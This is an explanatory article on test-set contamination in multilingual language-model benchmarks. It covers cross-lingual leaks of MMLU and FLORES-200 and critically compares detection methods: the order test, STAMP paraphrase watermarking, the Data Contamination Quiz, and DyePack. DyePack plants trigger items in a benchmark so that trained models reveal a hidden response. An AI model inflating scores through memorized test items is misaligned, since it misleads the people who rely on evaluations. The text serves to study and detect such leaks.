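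Accidental leaks also affect current models. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) presents the 30-billion-parameter model Soofi S. Its developers had meant to add paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard tests to its training data. Shortly after the release, outside readers noticed that the published dataset also contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, a hard science test, in English and in machine translation. Because they had published the data, the developers were able to disclose the leak and recalculate their average scores for all models without GPQA, and they did both.

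In a study of 20 benchmarks, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) found that some public base models, which have had only pre-training, write out complete test questions and answers that are not in their prompts. When the study gave no credit for these leaked items, some models' scores dropped substantially and the ranking changed. Evidently, models don't always forget leaked test items over the course of pre-training.

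### Correcting a contaminated score

Deliberate leaks can also help developers correct a contaminated benchmark score. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose inserting a few test items into the training data at known rates. Developers can then measure how the model behaves on text it has certainly seen, and use this to estimate how likely it is to have seen each of the other test items.

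An invented test of 500 questions shows why it isn't enough to drop the leaked items. Suppose that 150 questions leaked, and that they are harder than the rest. Without the leak, the model would answer 60 of them correctly, along with 240 of the other 350, for a true score of 60%. With the leak, it answers 142 of the 150:

Counting everything: (240 + 142)/500 = 76.4%

Dropping the leaked items: 240/350 = 68.6%

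Replacing the leaked items with an estimate of 60 correct: (240 + 60)/500 = 60%

The third calculation needs a good estimate of how the model would have scored on the leaked questions had it not seen them. The team used other language models to make this estimate and tested the method on the 8B Hubble models, where the clean twin gives the true score. As few as ten inserted items were enough to calibrate the detector of memorized text. On MMLU, the detectors almost perfectly separated questions the model had seen 64 or 256 times from unseen ones, but they did little better than guessing on questions it had seen once.

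Single copies also had small effects in the translation study, about 2 points at 8B parameters, so the detector mostly misses the less harmful leaks. The method is limited for multilingual benchmarks because only model developers can insert test items into the training data. Hubble's training data is also in English, so its results don't show whether a detector calibrated on English questions would recognize a memorized Czech one.

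## MMLU questions learned in one language and tested in another

A leaked FLORES sentence raised translation scores mainly when the model could link it to its translation. An MMLU leak can be simpler, because a single web page may contain both a question and its answer. A model might memorize the pair in Spanish and then be tested on the same question in English, or the other way round. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (Yao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) was the first to show that such a leak can raise scores in languages in which the model never saw the test.

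### Seven languages and one English test

The team used LLaMA3-8B to translate the MMLU test questions into seven languages. They then continued pre-training copies of two open models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B, each on the questions and answers in one of those languages, formatted as in the evaluation prompt. Each copy went through its questions 36 times. They trained other copies on the English originals, then tested all the copies zero-shot on the ordinary English test.

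| Language of the leaked questions | LLaMA3-8B | Gain | Qwen1.5-7B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 63.8% | – | 60.1% | – |
| English | 98.0% | 34.2 | 97.9% | 37.8 |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 16.8 | 77.5% | 17.4 |
| Italian | 79.9% | 16.1 | 75.0% | 14.9 |
| French | 79.2% | 15.3 | 76.1% | 16.0 |
| Chinese | 71.1% | 7.3 | 67.9% | 7.8 |
| Korean | 68.1% | 4.3 | 62.0% | 1.9 |
| Japanese | 66.2% | 2.3 | 62.3% | 2.3 |
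| German | 65.3% | 1.4 | 73.2% | 13.1 |

Yao and colleagues describe this as a consistent improvement of 5 to 10 points. The average gains are close to that range (9.1 points for LLaMA3 and 10.5 for Qwen), but only the two models exposed to Chinese had gains within it. For LLaMA3, Spanish questions gave about half the gain of the English originals, and German questions gave almost none.

The team notes that European languages helped more than Asian ones, perhaps because they share more pieces of words with English. German fits this pattern in Qwen but not in LLaMA3. Poor German translations can't explain the difference, since both models trained on the same ones, so something must have gone differently in LLaMA3's training.

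The effect was much larger on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. LLaMA3's score rose from 42.0% to between 81.7% and 95.1%, depending on the language, compared with 97.8% after training on the English problems. Most MathQA options are numbers, which look the same in Korean and English, so a model that has memorized which numbers go together can find the right option without understanding much of the new text. Tan and colleagues similarly suspected that names and numbers helped BLOOMZ recall FLORES sentences.

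### Replacing the wrong options

Three existing detectors, which look for memorized wording or a memorized order of items, missed nearly all the translated leaks. Yao and colleagues therefore tried an approach they call choice confusion, in which they made the test easier and checked whether the model's score rose.

One MMLU question asks what Socrates says the soul is harmed by lacking. The right answer is knowledge, and the wrong options are wealth, community and courage. For the easier version, the team replaced the wrong options with right answers to other questions and shuffled the order, so the options became "China", "knowledge", "Access Point" and "NH2−". Anyone who understands the question can rule out a country, a piece of network equipment and a chemical formula. A contaminated model may have trouble, because it has memorized all four as right answers.

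| Language of the leaked questions | LLaMA3-8B, easier test | Change from the original | Qwen1.5-7B, easier test | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 90.1% | +26.3 | 77.6% | +17.5 |
| English | 81.0% | −17.0 | 80.6% | −17.3 |
| Spanish | 62.8% | −17.8 | 72.9% | −4.6 |
| Italian | 70.8% | −9.1 | 70.1% | −5.0 |
| French | 36.5% | −42.7 | 68.7% | −7.5 |
| Chinese | 52.7% | −18.4 | 69.5% | +1.6 |
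| Korean | 47.1% | −21.0 | 63.3% | +1.3 |
| Japanese | 42.7% | −23.5 | 66.7% | +4.4 |
| German | 29.5% | −35.8 | 68.1% | −5.1 |

Every contaminated LLaMA3 model scored lower on the easier test than on the original. Three of the contaminated Qwen models improved slightly, but far less than the clean Qwen model did.

These results separate clean from contaminated models well, but the test is harder to apply to a model whose training history is unknown, because a model with a high score has little room to improve. On MathQA, the English-exposed LLaMA3 went from 97.8% to 98.1%, while the clean model gained 13.6 points. An uncontaminated model that started at 97.8% could have gained at most 2.2 points, so its small gain would also look suspicious.

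Yao and colleagues also ran the test on 12 released models. They flagged Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on MMLU because its score rose only 1.2 points, from 23.8% on the original to 25.0% on the easier version. Both scores are about what guessing would give, so a leak has not inflated them. A more likely explanation for the small gain is that Phi-2 could not handle the prompt format.

The test also changes the wrong options and the position of the right one at the same time. If the training text ended with the letter of the right answer, as the standard MMLU layout does, a model may have memorized the letter "B" rather than the answer "knowledge". Shuffling alone would then lower its score. Testing the model on the original options in a new order would separate the two effects.

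### Did the training damage the models?

The German-exposed LLaMA3 scored 29.5% on questions that the clean model answered correctly 90.1% of the time. Suppose that it guessed on a share r of the questions and answered the rest as well as the clean model:

0.25r + 0.901(1 − r) = 0.295, so r ≈ 0.93

It would have been guessing on 93% of the questions, and the Spanish-exposed model on 42% by the same calculation. Confusion between memorized answers could cause this by overriding knowledge the model still has. The 36 passes could also have erased much of that knowledge, in which case the model would fail on any new question, whatever its answer options.

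Testing the MMLU-exposed models on other benchmarks would distinguish the two explanations, but Yao and colleagues report each model only on the benchmark it had memorized. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, seven of the 14 models trained on translated questions scored below the clean model on the English ones. LLaMA3 lost 14.6 points after Korean exposure and Qwen lost 11.6. The team blames low-quality translations, but useless translations should have left the scores about the same, so drops this large suggest that the training also did harm.

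The deliberately contaminated *Gaperon* models showed a similar limit. When benchmark data made up more than 75% of the last training phase, the models memorized it, and scores collapsed if the test prompt differed even slightly from the training format. With 8% to 50% benchmark data, the 8B model also improved on CareQA, a medical test that had not leaked, from 39.4% to about 55%. The researchers think the ordinary text kept the model from overfitting. Yao and colleagues trained on test questions alone, which is closer to the case with more than 75% benchmark data.

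Part of the loss on the easier test is therefore probably damage, so the size of the loss is a poor measure of contamination. The main finding is more reliable, because damage would also lower scores on the English MMLU, yet learning the questions in Spanish still raised them by 16.8 points.

Some of that gain may have come from practice with exam questions rather than from memorized answers. One could check this by training a model on half of the translated questions and testing it on the English versions of the other half.

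### Arabic questions in four small models

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four open chat models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained every model on English questions and added none, 10%, 50% or all of the test questions in Arabic. They then tested the models on the English version.

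All four models improved with every increase in exposure. Mistral 7B, the largest, rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, mostly between 50% and 100% exposure. Llama 3.2 1B gained 9.9 points, Gemma 3 1B gained 6.4 and Qwen3 1.7B gained 2.8. Gemma's gain means little because the model started at 22.0%, below the guessing rate, and ended at 28.4%. It may only have learned to answer in the right format.

Abbas and colleagues added the Arabic questions to a fixed English set, so more exposure to test questions also meant more training. They acknowledge that their design can't separate the two, and they suggest keeping the amount of training constant and holding back some test questions. The experiment shows that training on Arabic test questions raises English scores, but other Arabic exam questions might have produced some of the rise.

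The second task was XQuAD, a reading test scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma improved from 0.36 to 0.61 and Llama from 0.36 to 0.57, but Mistral rose from 0.30 to 0.46 at 10% exposure and then fell to 0.11 at full exposure. As on Belebele, the passage contains the answer, so memorizing a question helps less than on MMLU, and practice with the task may explain much of the improvement. Mistral's drop is another sign that training on test items can harm a model.

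### The same answer in three languages

Two detectors designed for English text gave weak or inconsistent signals on these models, so Abbas and colleagues looked for signs of the leak in the models' answers across languages. They asked each MMLU question in English, Arabic and French, with the options shuffled, and counted how often a model gave the same answer in all three languages. Random, independent guesses would agree on 1/4 × 1/4 = 6.25% of the questions.

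| Model | English MMLU, no exposure | English MMLU, full exposure | Agreement, no exposure | Agreement, 50% exposure | Agreement, full exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% | 23.9% | 31.0% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% | 17.6% | 52.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% | 9.0% | 79.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% | 27.4% | 72.3% | 85.1% |

Agreement rose sharply in three models but by only about 7 points in Mistral, which had the largest gain on MMLU. An auditor relying on agreement would have worried most about Gemma and least about Mistral, although Mistral's score was more inflated than Gemma's.

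Gemma's figures also show why agreement is hard to interpret. At full exposure, it gave the same answer in all three languages on 85.1% of the questions but got only 28.4% right in English. If its accuracy was about the same in the agreement test, it gave the same wrong answer in all three languages on at least 85.1 − 28.4 = 56.7% of the questions. Memorizing the right answers would not produce that. A model that always picked the same letter would have 100% agreement and get about a quarter of the questions right, which is close to Gemma's result. Abbas and colleagues accept that a model's habits or the prompt can raise agreement, and they present the measure as a diagnostic rather than as proof of a leak.

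The 6.25% baseline is also too low for any model that scores above chance. A model that gets 60% right in each of three languages independently, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options, will still give the same answer in all three on about 22% of the questions. A clean version of the same model is a better reference, but outsiders rarely have one, and its figure can be unstable. Qwen's clean figure of 9.0% has a standard deviation of 11.7 points over three random seeds.

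### From English into the other languages

These experiments trained models on translated questions and tested the models in English. In practice, leaks mostly go from English to other languages, because the original questions are in English and have been online for years. infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which searches large text collections for test items, found 28.4% of MMLU's entries in DCLM-baseline, an open collection of filtered web text. In six snapshots of the web from 2025, the share was between 9.0% and 13.5%. *Gaperon* reports a similar search of the training data for the open OLMo models, which found 24% of MMLU's questions in the data for OLMo 2, up from 1% for OLMo 1. One educational website had published much of the electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations.

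For anyone comparing languages, the important question is whether such a leak also raises scores on the translated versions of MMLU. Yao and colleagues tested their contaminated LLaMA3 models on MMLU in several languages and averaged the results. The French-exposed model had the best average. The English-exposed model averaged 51.97%, second to last among the exposure languages. If that average covers English and the seven translations, its 98.0% in English pulls the average up, and the other seven come to about

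(8 × 51.97 − 98.0)/7 ≈ 45.4%

A model that had memorized nearly every answer in English got fewer than half right in the other languages. Some English knowledge may still have transferred, since the ranking alone doesn't show whether the model beat the clean LLaMA3 on the translations. Repeated training on English text may also have made the model worse in other languages, which would hide any gain from transfer.

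Yao and colleagues suggest that French could be the best choice for a developer with the resources to continue pre-training in only one language. But their models trained on the test questions, so the average scores measure how well memorized answers transfer to other languages and are weak evidence about which language a model learns most from.

Two newer studies measured how far facts spread between languages during pre-training. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained bilingual models from scratch and inserted 2,048 invented facts, such as the name of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in varied wording, and the team used every combination of these counts. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions and fitted a line to the results:

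accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

The ratio β_B/β_A measures how much reading a fact in language B helps a model answer a question in language A, relative to reading the fact in language A. A ratio of 100% would mean the language of the text made no difference.

For a model with 360 million parameters, the ratio was 0.9% between English and Arabic and 1.9% between English and Russian. With 7 billion parameters it reached 5.9%, so 1,000 exposures in the other language had about the same effect as 59 in the test language.

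The team attributed the barrier between languages to their different tokens. When they made a copy of English with identical sentences but separate token numbers, facts learned in one copy did not transfer to the other (the ratio was −2.6%, effectively zero). When matching tokens shared half of their internal representation, the ratio rose to 82.7%. This could explain why questions in Spanish, French and Italian, which share an alphabet and many word pieces with English, helped more in English than questions in Japanese or Korean did. Arabic and Russian don't share these with English, so the ratio may be higher for a pair like English and Spanish than for English paired with either of them.

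In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training a small English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. Before this training, they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts, so the model could only have learned those facts in English. A large majority of the facts it knew in English did not carry over to Persian. Facts about world-famous subjects carried over better than facts about Persian ones, which are much rarer in English text.

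The choice of wrong answer options also affected the result there. When the team drew them at random, the model seemed to transfer more, because it could often find the right answer by association, such as by matching a Persian name to an Iranian city.

### Larger models and recall in translation

Both of these studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may transfer more. *OWL* (2025) tested recall of 20 well-known books, using excerpts newly translated into languages such as Yoruba and Maithili. GPT-4o named the title and author of 69% of these excerpts. When the researchers masked a character's name, GPT-4o filled in the right one 6% of the time. A large model can therefore recognize a text in a language it has probably never seen it in, but it recalls few details. An MMLU question lies somewhere between these two tasks, because the model needs a specific answer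 but only has to pick it from four options.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that models recalled more facts when they could work through other languages before answering. Reasoning models could similarly translate a Latvian test question into English in their written reasoning and recognize the leaked English version. The models in Yao and colleagues' experiment answered immediately, so the results may understate the effect of leaked questions on current models.

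### How much a leak in English could widen the gap

The OLMo search allows a rough estimate of the effect on one model. OLMo 2 7B scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the rest. If the leak caused the whole difference, it added

0.24 × 6.2 ≈ 1.5 points

to the English score. If half of the gain carried over to another language, as it did from Spanish to English in LLaMA3, the translated score would rise by about 0.7 points. At the 5.9% ratio from the invented facts, it would rise by less than 0.1. The gap between English and the other language would widen by 0.7 to 1.4 points.

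Even the 1.5 points may be too high. EuroLLM and the clean *Gaperon* models, which trained on different mixtures of data, also did more than 6 points better on the same questions, so these questions may be easier, or common in other training sets too. The search also looked only for the question, which may have appeared online without its answer. However, a larger model that memorizes more from each copy could gain more than 1.5 points, which would widen the gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead of almost 14 points in English over Latvian is too large for a leak of this size to explain, but o1's 4-point lead is much closer to it.

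## Why two audits of FLORES-200 disagree

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data have to look for signs of contamination in its behaviour. Two audits did this for FLORES-200 and got conflicting results. In *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024) found signs of contamination in all seven models they tested. In October 2026, Uppadhyay and colleagues also tested seven models, six of them in 204 languages, and found signs of contamination in 15 of 1,252 model-language pairs (1.2%). Sunayana Sitaram of Microsoft Research is an author of both papers, so rivalry between research groups doesn't explain the conflict.

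| | 2024 audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Order test | STAMP |
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each with its chat version; Aya 23 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 4B, Phi-4, Aya Expanse 8B and 32B, Tiny Aya |
| One verdict for | Each model | Each model in each language |
| Significance threshold | 0.13% | 5% |
| Flagged on FLORES-200 | 7 of 7 | 15 of 1,252 |

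The difference in models can explain only part of the gap, because both audits include Llama 3.1 8B. The 2024 audit flagged it, and the 2026 audit flagged it in 3 of 204 languages. The audits also count different things. Every model in the 2026 audit was flagged in at least one language, so counting any such model as contaminated would again give 7 of 7. But that rule would be useless, because 204 tests at the 5% level produce about ten false positives for a clean model.

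Whether Llama 3.1 8B is contaminated also matters for Tan and colleagues' work, which used its chat version as the uncontaminated comparison for BLOOMZ. The 2024 audit flagged the chat version too.

### Searching for matching text

Uppadhyay and colleagues suggest that the earlier method measured overlap in wording, while theirs measured memorization. Kocyigit and colleagues had used an n-gram search, which looks in the training data for runs of tokens from the test items. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, warn that such searches produce many false positives. For example, SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia text, matches any training set that includes Wikipedia.

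Kocyigit and colleagues found about three in ten of FLORES-200's English test sentences in ordinary web text. An n-gram search can miss leaked text that has been paraphrased or translated.

The suggested explanation, text overlap, doesn't fit the 2024 audit's result of 7 of 7 because that audit didn't search for matching text. It had no access to training data and instead compared the probabilities that a model gives to a text, which is also a way to look for memorization.

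Yao and colleagues used a related check that needs no access to training data. They gave their models the beginning of a test item and counted how often the next few tokens matched the original. On MMLU, the clean LLaMA3-8B matched 10.0% of the time, and the version trained on the English test matched 73.3% of the time. Versions trained on a translation of the test matched only 2.3% to 4.8% of the time, although most of them scored higher than the clean model on the English test.

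### The order test

Benchmarks circulate as files whose items have a fixed order. A model trained on such a file several times may learn that order. Oren and colleagues test whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to a random one.

The test cuts the benchmark into blocks of neighbouring items, called shards. For each shard i, it computes

s_i = log p(items in published order) − average of log p(the same items, shuffled)

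where log p is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. A t-test then checks whether the average of the s_i over all r shards is above zero:

t = s̄ / (SD/√r)

Suppose five shards give 2, 3, −1, 4 and 2. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so t = 2/(1.87/√5) ≈ 2.4. A clean model would produce a t at least this high about 4% of the time (p ≈ 0.04). Real tests usually use about 50 shards.

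The calculation assumes that the items are exchangeable, which means that every order of them was equally likely to begin with:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), x_π(2), …, x_π(n)) for every reordering π

If this holds, a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark can't systematically assign higher probability to the published order than to other orders, and the false-alarm rate equals the chosen threshold.

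Oren and colleagues tried the test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on 20 billion tokens, including test sets of about 1,000 items. When the data contained one copy of a test set, the test did not detect it. The test became reliable at around four copies, and with ten copies the p-values were below one in a billion. They also tested four public models on eight English benchmarks. The only strong result was for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions (p = 0.001). There were weaker signs that Llama 2 and Mistral had trained on MMLU.

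The 2024 audit tested seven models on seven multilingual benchmarks and flagged far more, 45 of the 49 pairings. Its threshold of 0.13% would produce about 0.06 false alarms in 49 tests of clean models, so chance can't explain the result. Either nearly all of these benchmarks had leaked into nearly all of these models, or something else made the published order more probable.

### Neighbouring sentences in FLORES-200

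FLORES-200 uses the English sentences of its predecessor, FLORES-101. To choose them, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021, *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*) picked articles at random and took consecutive sentences from each, usually three to five. The 3,001 sentences come from 842 articles, and the public files list each article's sentences one after another.

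These sentences are not exchangeable. After "Insects were the first animals to take to the air", any competent model, whether or not it was trained on the file, can predict a sentence about how flight helped insects escape their enemies more easily than one about a football match.

The public test split has 1,012 sentences from 281 articles, so 731 of its 1,011 neighbouring pairs, or 72%, come from the same article. In a shuffled shard of 100 sentences, only about 3% of neighbouring pairs come from the same article. If following a sentence from the same article raises a sentence's log probability by 2, making it about seven times as probable, the published order has a total log probability about 2 × (72 − 3) = 138 higher per shard than the shuffled order. The real gain would be smaller, because related sentences further back in the shard can still raise a shuffled sentence's probability.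 But it would be positive in almost every shard, and a t-test detects even small differences if they are consistent.

How the 2024 audit pooled languages could have made this worse. It spread 5,000 items evenly over all the languages of a benchmark and cut them into 48 shards. With about 200 languages, that is 25 sentences per language and about four languages per shard. If the audit listed one language after another, the published order had long stretches in a single language, while the shuffled versions switched language at most sentences. Even an uncontaminated model would then assign a much higher probability to the published order. Ahuja and colleagues don't describe how they joined the languages, so we can't tell whether this happened.

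Both points about FLORES-200 are inferences from how Goyal and colleagues built the benchmark and from the audit's description of its sample. None of the papers discussed here makes either point.

The audit describes exchangeability as common to many datasets but reports no check of it and no test on a model known to be clean. Oren and colleagues used two kinds of model as controls, BioMedLM, which was trained only on medical literature, and GPT-2 models, which are older than MMLU. Neither could have been trained on MMLU, but the order test flagged at least one of them on 14 of the benchmark's 57 subject files. Oren and colleagues set those files aside because they could have produced false alarms.

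Some of the 2024 audit's flags on XNLI and XStoryCloze may still reflect real leaks. *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) had applied the order test to older models and flagged none of the three open ones on either benchmark, while the 2024 audit flagged all seven newer models on both. If the published order of those benchmarks were easier for any model, the test should have flagged the older ones too. *MEGAVERSE* didn't apply the test to FLORES, so there is no such comparison for that benchmark.

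Two further tests would help settle the question. One is to run the order test on GPT-2, which came out in 2019, two years before FLORES-101. If the test flags GPT-2, the published order is causing the flag. The other is to shuffle whole articles, keeping each article's sentences together, since Goyal and colleagues chose the articles at random. The shuffle would have to stay within one language and one source, such as Wikinews, in case the files group articles by source.

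*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) still uses the order test, with 10,000 shuffles and a threshold of 0.037% to allow for its 27 benchmark-model pairs. A strict threshold protects against chance results, but it doesn't help when a published order is easier for every model to predict.

### Leaks that the order test misses

The order test can also miss a leak that is known to exist. Yao and colleagues ran it on the models they had deliberately trained on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and MathQA.

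| Training | Model and benchmark pairings | Flagged at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| None of the tests (clean) | 6 | 0 |
| English test | 6 | 2 |
| Translated test | 42 | 1 |

Both flags in the second row are for MathQA. LLaMA3-8B scored 98.0% on MMLU after training on the English test, but its p-value was 0.34, about the same as the clean model's 0.33. The single flag in the last row is weak evidence, since 42 tests of clean models would produce about two flags. Its p-value of 0.0031 would also not have met the 2024 audit's threshold.

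A likely reason is that the models learned the items without learning their order. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) argue that the order test works only if a model sees large parts of the benchmark in one context window. If training splits the items or mixes them with other text, the model cannot learn their order. The test would probably also miss the leak in BLOOMZ, which was trained on the FLORES-200 sentences as separate translation exercises.

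### Comparing originals with paraphrases

Rastogi and colleagues' method, STAMP, doesn't depend on the order of the items. Before releasing a benchmark, its makers have a language model rewrite every item several times. They publish one version of each, chosen at random, and keep the others private. If a model later assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the private ones, it has probably trained on the published ones.

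The measure of surprise is perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A text of three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. For each item i, the test computes

d_i = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

and a one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average of the d_i is below zero. A clean model has no reason to prefer the public versions, because chance decided which ones to publish.

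Each version also carries a watermark. At each step of writing, the language model slightly favours a random part of its vocabulary, chosen using a secret key. Versions written with different keys therefore differ in a systematic way that is hard for a reader to notice.

Rastogi and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model further on 6.7 billion tokens, which included four English benchmarks of 1,000 items, with each item appearing only once. STAMP detected all four, with p-values below 0.001. The order test had detected nothing when the training data contained only one copy.

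The 2026 audit had to use the method on benchmarks that were already public. Uppadhyay and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 (397 billion parameters) write nine paraphrases of each item, then compared them with the original. Rastogi and colleagues state that their method doesn't work for content already online, because the original and the paraphrases then come from different writers. They showed this with a simple classifier based only on which words a text contains. It scored 0.83 at telling original MMLU questions from rewritten ones, but only 0.53 at telling two watermarked rewrites apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

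Language models also tend to assign lower perplexity to text by other language models than to human text, which biases the comparison. Suppose that a clean model has a perplexity of 30 on the human sentences and 25 on the paraphrases, so the average difference is +5. If a leak lowers the perplexity on the human sentences to 27, the difference is still +2, and a test that looks for values below zero misses the leak.

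Rastogi and colleagues criticize PaCoST, an older detector, for comparing originals with paraphrases in this way. In their experiment, PaCoST detected only one of the four leaks. The 2026 audit's version of STAMP makes a similar comparison, so it may also miss many leaks.

The bias can also go the other way. In a language that Qwen writes badly, clumsy paraphrases would make the original look less surprising, and the test could flag a clean model. Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrase quality varies between languages, which adds noise to the test.

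### Fewer flags than chance would produce

At a 5% threshold, a well-calibrated test flags about 5% of clean pairings. In the 2026 audit, several benchmarks had far fewer flags than that:

| Benchmark | Pairings flagged | Share | Flags expected if all were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | 15 of 1,252 | 1.2% | 63 |
| INCLUDE | 3 of 308 | 1.0% | 15 |
| Global MMLU | 5 of 292 | 1.7% | 15 |
| MILU | 0 of 77 | 0.0% | 4 |
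| MGSM | 35 of 77 | 45.5% | 4 |
| PAWS-X | 19 of 28 | 67.9% | 1 |

The first four benchmarks have 23 flags in total, while a calibrated test on clean models would give about 96. The pairings aren't independent, because each benchmark has largely the same questions or sentences in many languages, or comes from similar sources. This makes the number of flags more variable but doesn't change the expected number. The shortfall therefore suggests that the test is biased against flagging, as it would be if models assigned the paraphrases higher probability than the originals.

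The release dates that Uppadhyay and colleagues list allow a further check on the test, because some models are older than the benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B came out in July 2024, months before INCLUDE, MILU and Global MMLU, so it can't have trained on them in their published form. The test flagged none of its 97 pairings with these benchmarks, where about five false alarms would be normal. Six of the models came out before IndicParam, which was released in November 2025, and the test flagged 3 of their 57 pairings with it. In total, the test flagged 3 of these 154 pairings, or 2%.

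FLORES-200's rate of 1.2% is similar, so by this test it looks like a benchmark that the models have never seen. But a leaked benchmark could look the same if the test is too weak to detect the leak, and the audit doesn't show how well the test detects leaks of FLORES-200. Running the test on BLOOMZ, whose training data is known to contain the sentences, would show this, but neither audit included BLOOMZ.

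The high rates for PAWS-X and MGSM are better evidence of leaks, because the test flagged them despite probably being biased against flagging. But that bias may differ between benchmarks. PAWS-X consists of sentence pairs with very similar wording, which may be hard to paraphrase well. If the paraphrases are poor, even a model that was never trained on PAWS-X might prefer the originals.

Translation scores offer some independent evidence about Llama 3.1 8B. Its chat version scored far below BLOOMZ in Tan and colleagues' experiment, so it had not memorized FLORES-200 to nearly the same extent. A small leak remains possible, because a single copy of each sentence pair added little to the scores of Kocyigit and colleagues' models.

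A better test would compare the benchmark with similar text that no model has seen. *Excess Separability* (2026) states that, for such a comparison, guesses about which set an item came from must be no better than chance when based on its text alone. The paper notes that most benchmarks have no matching set. FLORES-200 may be an exception, because its 992 withheld sentences come from the same three sources as the public ones, and Goyal and colleagues chose them in the same way. Meta, which holds the withheld sentences, could run any open model on its own computers and compare the model's perplexity on the public and withheld sentences in every language, without exposing the withheld ones. None of the papers discussed here proposes this test.

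### The Data Contamination Quiz

The order test and STAMP both need the probability of every token in a text, which the makers of closed models generally don't provide. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) describes a test that needs only a model's replies. Each question names a dataset and shows an original test item from it, three copies with some words replaced by synonyms, and the option "none of the provided options". The model has to pick the exact wording from the dataset. In one example, a hotel chain "is investing" £35 million in the original and "is spending" it in a copy.

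A model that guesses at random is right 20% of the time. But models favour some answer positions, so Golchin and Surdeanu first give a quiz that leaves out the original and offers four altered copies. They then place the original only in positions that the model chose less often than chance. The best result over these positions is the maximum estimate of contamination. The minimum estimate corrects for guessing:

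κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of correct answers, and p_e is how often the model chose the same position when the original wasn't among the options. If a model picks the original 40% of the time and chose that position 15% of the time without it, the minimum is (0.40 − 0.15)/0.85 ≈ 29%.

Uppadhyay and colleagues gave the quiz to the same seven models on eight benchmarks, with 100 items for each language. FLORES-200 was not included, so the results don't show which of the two audits is right. PAWS-X (32.6%) and MGSM (30.9%) had the highest average maximum rates, and also the highest STAMP rates. The other six benchmarks averaged between 14.7% and 21.7%. Individual models sometimes fell well below 20%, probably because the quiz puts the original in positions those models tend to avoid.

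An accidental experiment shows how much the prompt can affect the result. The English parts of MGSM and AfriMGSM, its extension to African languages, contained 100 identical items, and only the dataset name in the prompt differed. Changing the name moved recognition by 1 percentage point for Aya Expanse 8B, by 23 points for Gemma 3 12B, and by 9.7 points on average. The effect largely cancelled out across the seven models, which averaged 44.0% and 45.7% under the two names. For a single model, it is large enough to make a 10-point gap between two benchmarks meaningless.

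Recognition scores are just as hard to compare across languages, because GPT-4.1 wrote the altered copies and changed the text much less in some languages than in others. It changed only 5.8% of the text in the Amharic part of AfriMGSM, but 48.1% in the English part of Global MMLU. When the copies are almost identical to the original, even a model that has memorized the item may be unable to pick it out. A low score in Amharic can therefore result from a poor quiz rather than a lack of contamination. Recognition on MGSM averaged 44.0% in English and 29.6% in the other languages, but for the same reason this gap may not mean that the English version leaked more widely.

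Benchmark makers who plan ahead have a better way to detect contamination in closed models. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes planted items into a test set before release, so that a model trained on it learns a hidden response to a trigger. Anyone can then check the model's replies for that response. The method caught every contaminated model in the experiments, and its false-alarm rate, which can be calculated exactly, was 0.000073% on a harder version of MMLU. DyePack can't help with the public part of FLORES-200, which has been online for years.

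### What developers could settle

The simplest way to resolve the dispute is for developers to search their own training data, but they rarely report doing so. Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed model releases and found that 87% had no contamination analysis, including the releases of all eight closed models. None of those eight releases listed the languages in the model's training data, while 60% of the open-weight releases did. Only one of the eight listed the languages in its multilingual tests.

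The count of three releases with a contamination analysis is too high, because only the method listed for Llama 3 is designed to find leaked test items. That method, ConTAM, looks for runs of tokens that a test shares with the training data. For Gemma, the review lists quality reweighting, which changes how much different texts count in training, and for GPT-OSS it lists TroubleshootingBench, a test of laboratory problem-solving.

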